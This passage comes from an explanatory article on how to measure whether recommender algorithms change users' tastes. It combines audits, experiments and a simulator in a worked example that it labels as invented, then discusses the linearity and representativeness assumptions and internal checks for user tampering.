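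The evidence for this mechanism is incomplete, because the researchers inferred the recommender's update from the feeds. People also played a larger share of what they were offered in almost every category, which could be due to better matching or to a change in the people. The platform's ranking takes the time of day into account, so people who stayed up later might have received a different mix anyway. In the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations was only 0.6% higher in the treated group than among the controls, which is surprising if the recommender had detected a taste for celebrities.

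Even so, the experiment shows why a later change in someone's feed doesn't prove that the person has changed. To test whether the change was in the person or the recommender, the platform could keep a copy of its recommender from before the campaign. Afterwards, it would serve half of the treated users and half of the controls from this copy, using only their histories from before the campaign. If the treated users still behaved differently from the controls, they would have changed, at least in their habits, though perhaps not in their tastes. If the difference appeared only with the updated recommender, it would come from what the recommender had learned.

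### Joining an audit, an experiment and a simulator

An audit measures how much a policy changes exposure, and an experiment measures how much people respond to each unit of exposure. A simulator uses both measurements to project effects over time. The numbers in the following example are invented.

In the audit, hostile political posts make up 15% of the algorithmic feed and 10% of the baseline, a chronological feed. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3 to 7.

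Researchers raise the share of hostile posts shown to a treated group by 10 percentage points for eight weeks. Both groups then choose from the same test sets, and the treated group picks hostile posts 2 points more often than the control group (interval 0.5 to 3.5). The response is therefore 0.2 points per point of exposure (interval 0.05 to 0.35).

**The combined estimate.** Multiplying the two gives the expected shift after eight weeks:

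5 × 0.2 = 1 percentage point

If the errors in the two studies are independent, the margin of error is approximately

√((5 × 0.15)² + (0.2 × 2)²) = 0.85

The estimated shift is thus 1 point, with an interval from 0.15 to 1.85. Most of the uncertainty comes from the experiment. Even an unlimited number of sock puppets would only reduce the margin from 0.85 to 0.75, so the money would be better spent on more participants.

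**The simulator.** To look further ahead, the tester needs two more quantities. One is *k*, the fraction of a shift that survives from one eight-week period to the next. The other is *f*, the number of extra points of hostile content that the recommender shows for each point by which a person's choices have shifted. The simulator then repeats this calculation:

new shift = *k* × old shift + 0.2 × (5 + *f* × old shift)

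After six periods, or 48 weeks, the results are as follows. The range covers only the uncertainty in the response, from 0.05 to 0.35.

| Assumption | Shift after 48 weeks | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the shift fades each period, and the feed doesn't react (*k* = 0.5, *f* = 0) | 2.0 points | 0.5 to 3.4 |
| Half fades, and the feed reacts (*k* = 0.5, *f* = 1) | 2.9 points | 0.5 to 7.3 |
| Nothing fades, and the feed doesn't react (*k* = 1, *f* = 0) | 6.0 points | 1.5 to 10.5 |
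| Nothing fades, and the feed reacts (*k* = 1, *f* = 1) | 9.9 points | 1.7 to 25.3 |

The same eight-week result leads to a forecast of 2 points or 10, depending on *k* and *f*, which the original audit and experiment didn't measure. A follow-up after the treatment ends would give an estimate of *k*. To estimate *f*, an auditor could run accounts that choose hostile posts at slightly different rates and compare their feeds. Until someone has measured both, the tester should report the whole table.

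### Where the calculation can fail

The multiplication assumes that the response is linear, so that 5 extra points of exposure have half the effect of 10. Piccardi and colleagues' results cast some doubt on this. They cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% in one group and raised it by 23% in the other, but the effects on warmth were similar in size. Per percentage point, the response to the increase was nearly five times as large. The intervals are wide enough that the true response could still be linear. A better test would change exposure in one direction by three or four different amounts.

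It also assumes that the content in the experiment resembles the content the algorithm adds. A real algorithm changes many things at once. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm showed more posts by political activists and more entertainment, but 58% fewer posts from news organisations. An experiment that only adds activists' posts would miss any effect of seeing fewer news posts.

The third assumption is that the people in the experiment resemble the users in the audit. Even if they do on average, multiplying averages can give the wrong answer. Suppose half of all users get 10 extra points of hostile content and shift by 0.4 points for each, while the other half get no extra content and wouldn't respond if they did. The average exposure is 5 points and the average response is 0.2, and multiplying them gives a shift of 1 point. The true average shift is 2 points, because the people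 who see the most are also the most responsive. This could matter in practice, since Republicans and independents seemed to account for most of the effect in Gauthier and colleagues' results. A tester should do the calculation separately for each group, ideally with exposure data from real users. The data behind *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, for example, include both the algorithmic and the chronological Twitter feeds of 806 people, collected at the same time.

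Published figures from X show that the method can go badly wrong. In Morosini and colleagues' audit, polarising posts were 32% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Piccardi and colleagues found that seeing 23% more hostile posts made people 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party. Scaling that effect up to 32% suggests that switching on X's algorithm would make people about 3.5 degrees colder. When Gauthier and colleagues switched it on, they found no effect on affective polarisation.

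The mismatch may have arisen because the audit took place more than a year after Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, because it used AI agents instead of people, or because "polarising" and "hostile" posts aren't quite the same. But a tester who had only the first two studies would have made a confident and probably wrong prediction. Researchers should trust a direct experiment on the whole algorithm, where they can run one, over the product of two indirect estimates.

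### Whether a policy was chosen because it shifts people

Even if a direct experiment confirms that a platform's policy shifts its users' tastes, the shift may be a side effect of showing what gets clicks today, as it was with Carroll and colleagues' myopic policy. An outsider who sees only the feeds and the users can't distinguish this from user tampering.

The first internal evidence to look for is what the company rewarded: the training objective, how far ahead it counts engagement, and the measures managers used to choose between finished versions. If none of these depended on behaviour after the immediate response, later gains from changed tastes can't explain why the company chose the policy. But managers who picked the version with the most active users after three months may have selected for changes in users without intending to.

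To find out where the three-month advantage came from, the company could then serve users of the winning and losing versions from the same frozen recommender, which would use only their histories from before the test. If the advantage disappeared at once, the winning version had probably just ranked videos better. If it remained, that version had gained partly by changing its users, and their choices from a fixed test set would show whether their tastes had changed or only their habits.

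Engineers could also check a recommender trained by reinforcement learning for items that it predicts will lose clicks now but gain more later. Such items would be suspicious, but they wouldn't prove tampering, because a long-horizon recommender might show them only to learn what people already like. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, showing a clip that would normally have ranked too low to appear led to weeks of extra use, possibly because it helped the recommender learn about users' existing tastes.

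Retraining a recommender on users whose preferences follow a fixed course can separate items it shows to gain useful information from items it shows to change preferences, because the retrained policy should still show the informative ones. Engineers can't fix real people's preferences this way, so they would have to use simulated users and check them against experiments on real people first. Vetted researchers could request some of a company's records under the EU's data-access rules, but they would need the company's engineers to help retrain the recommender.
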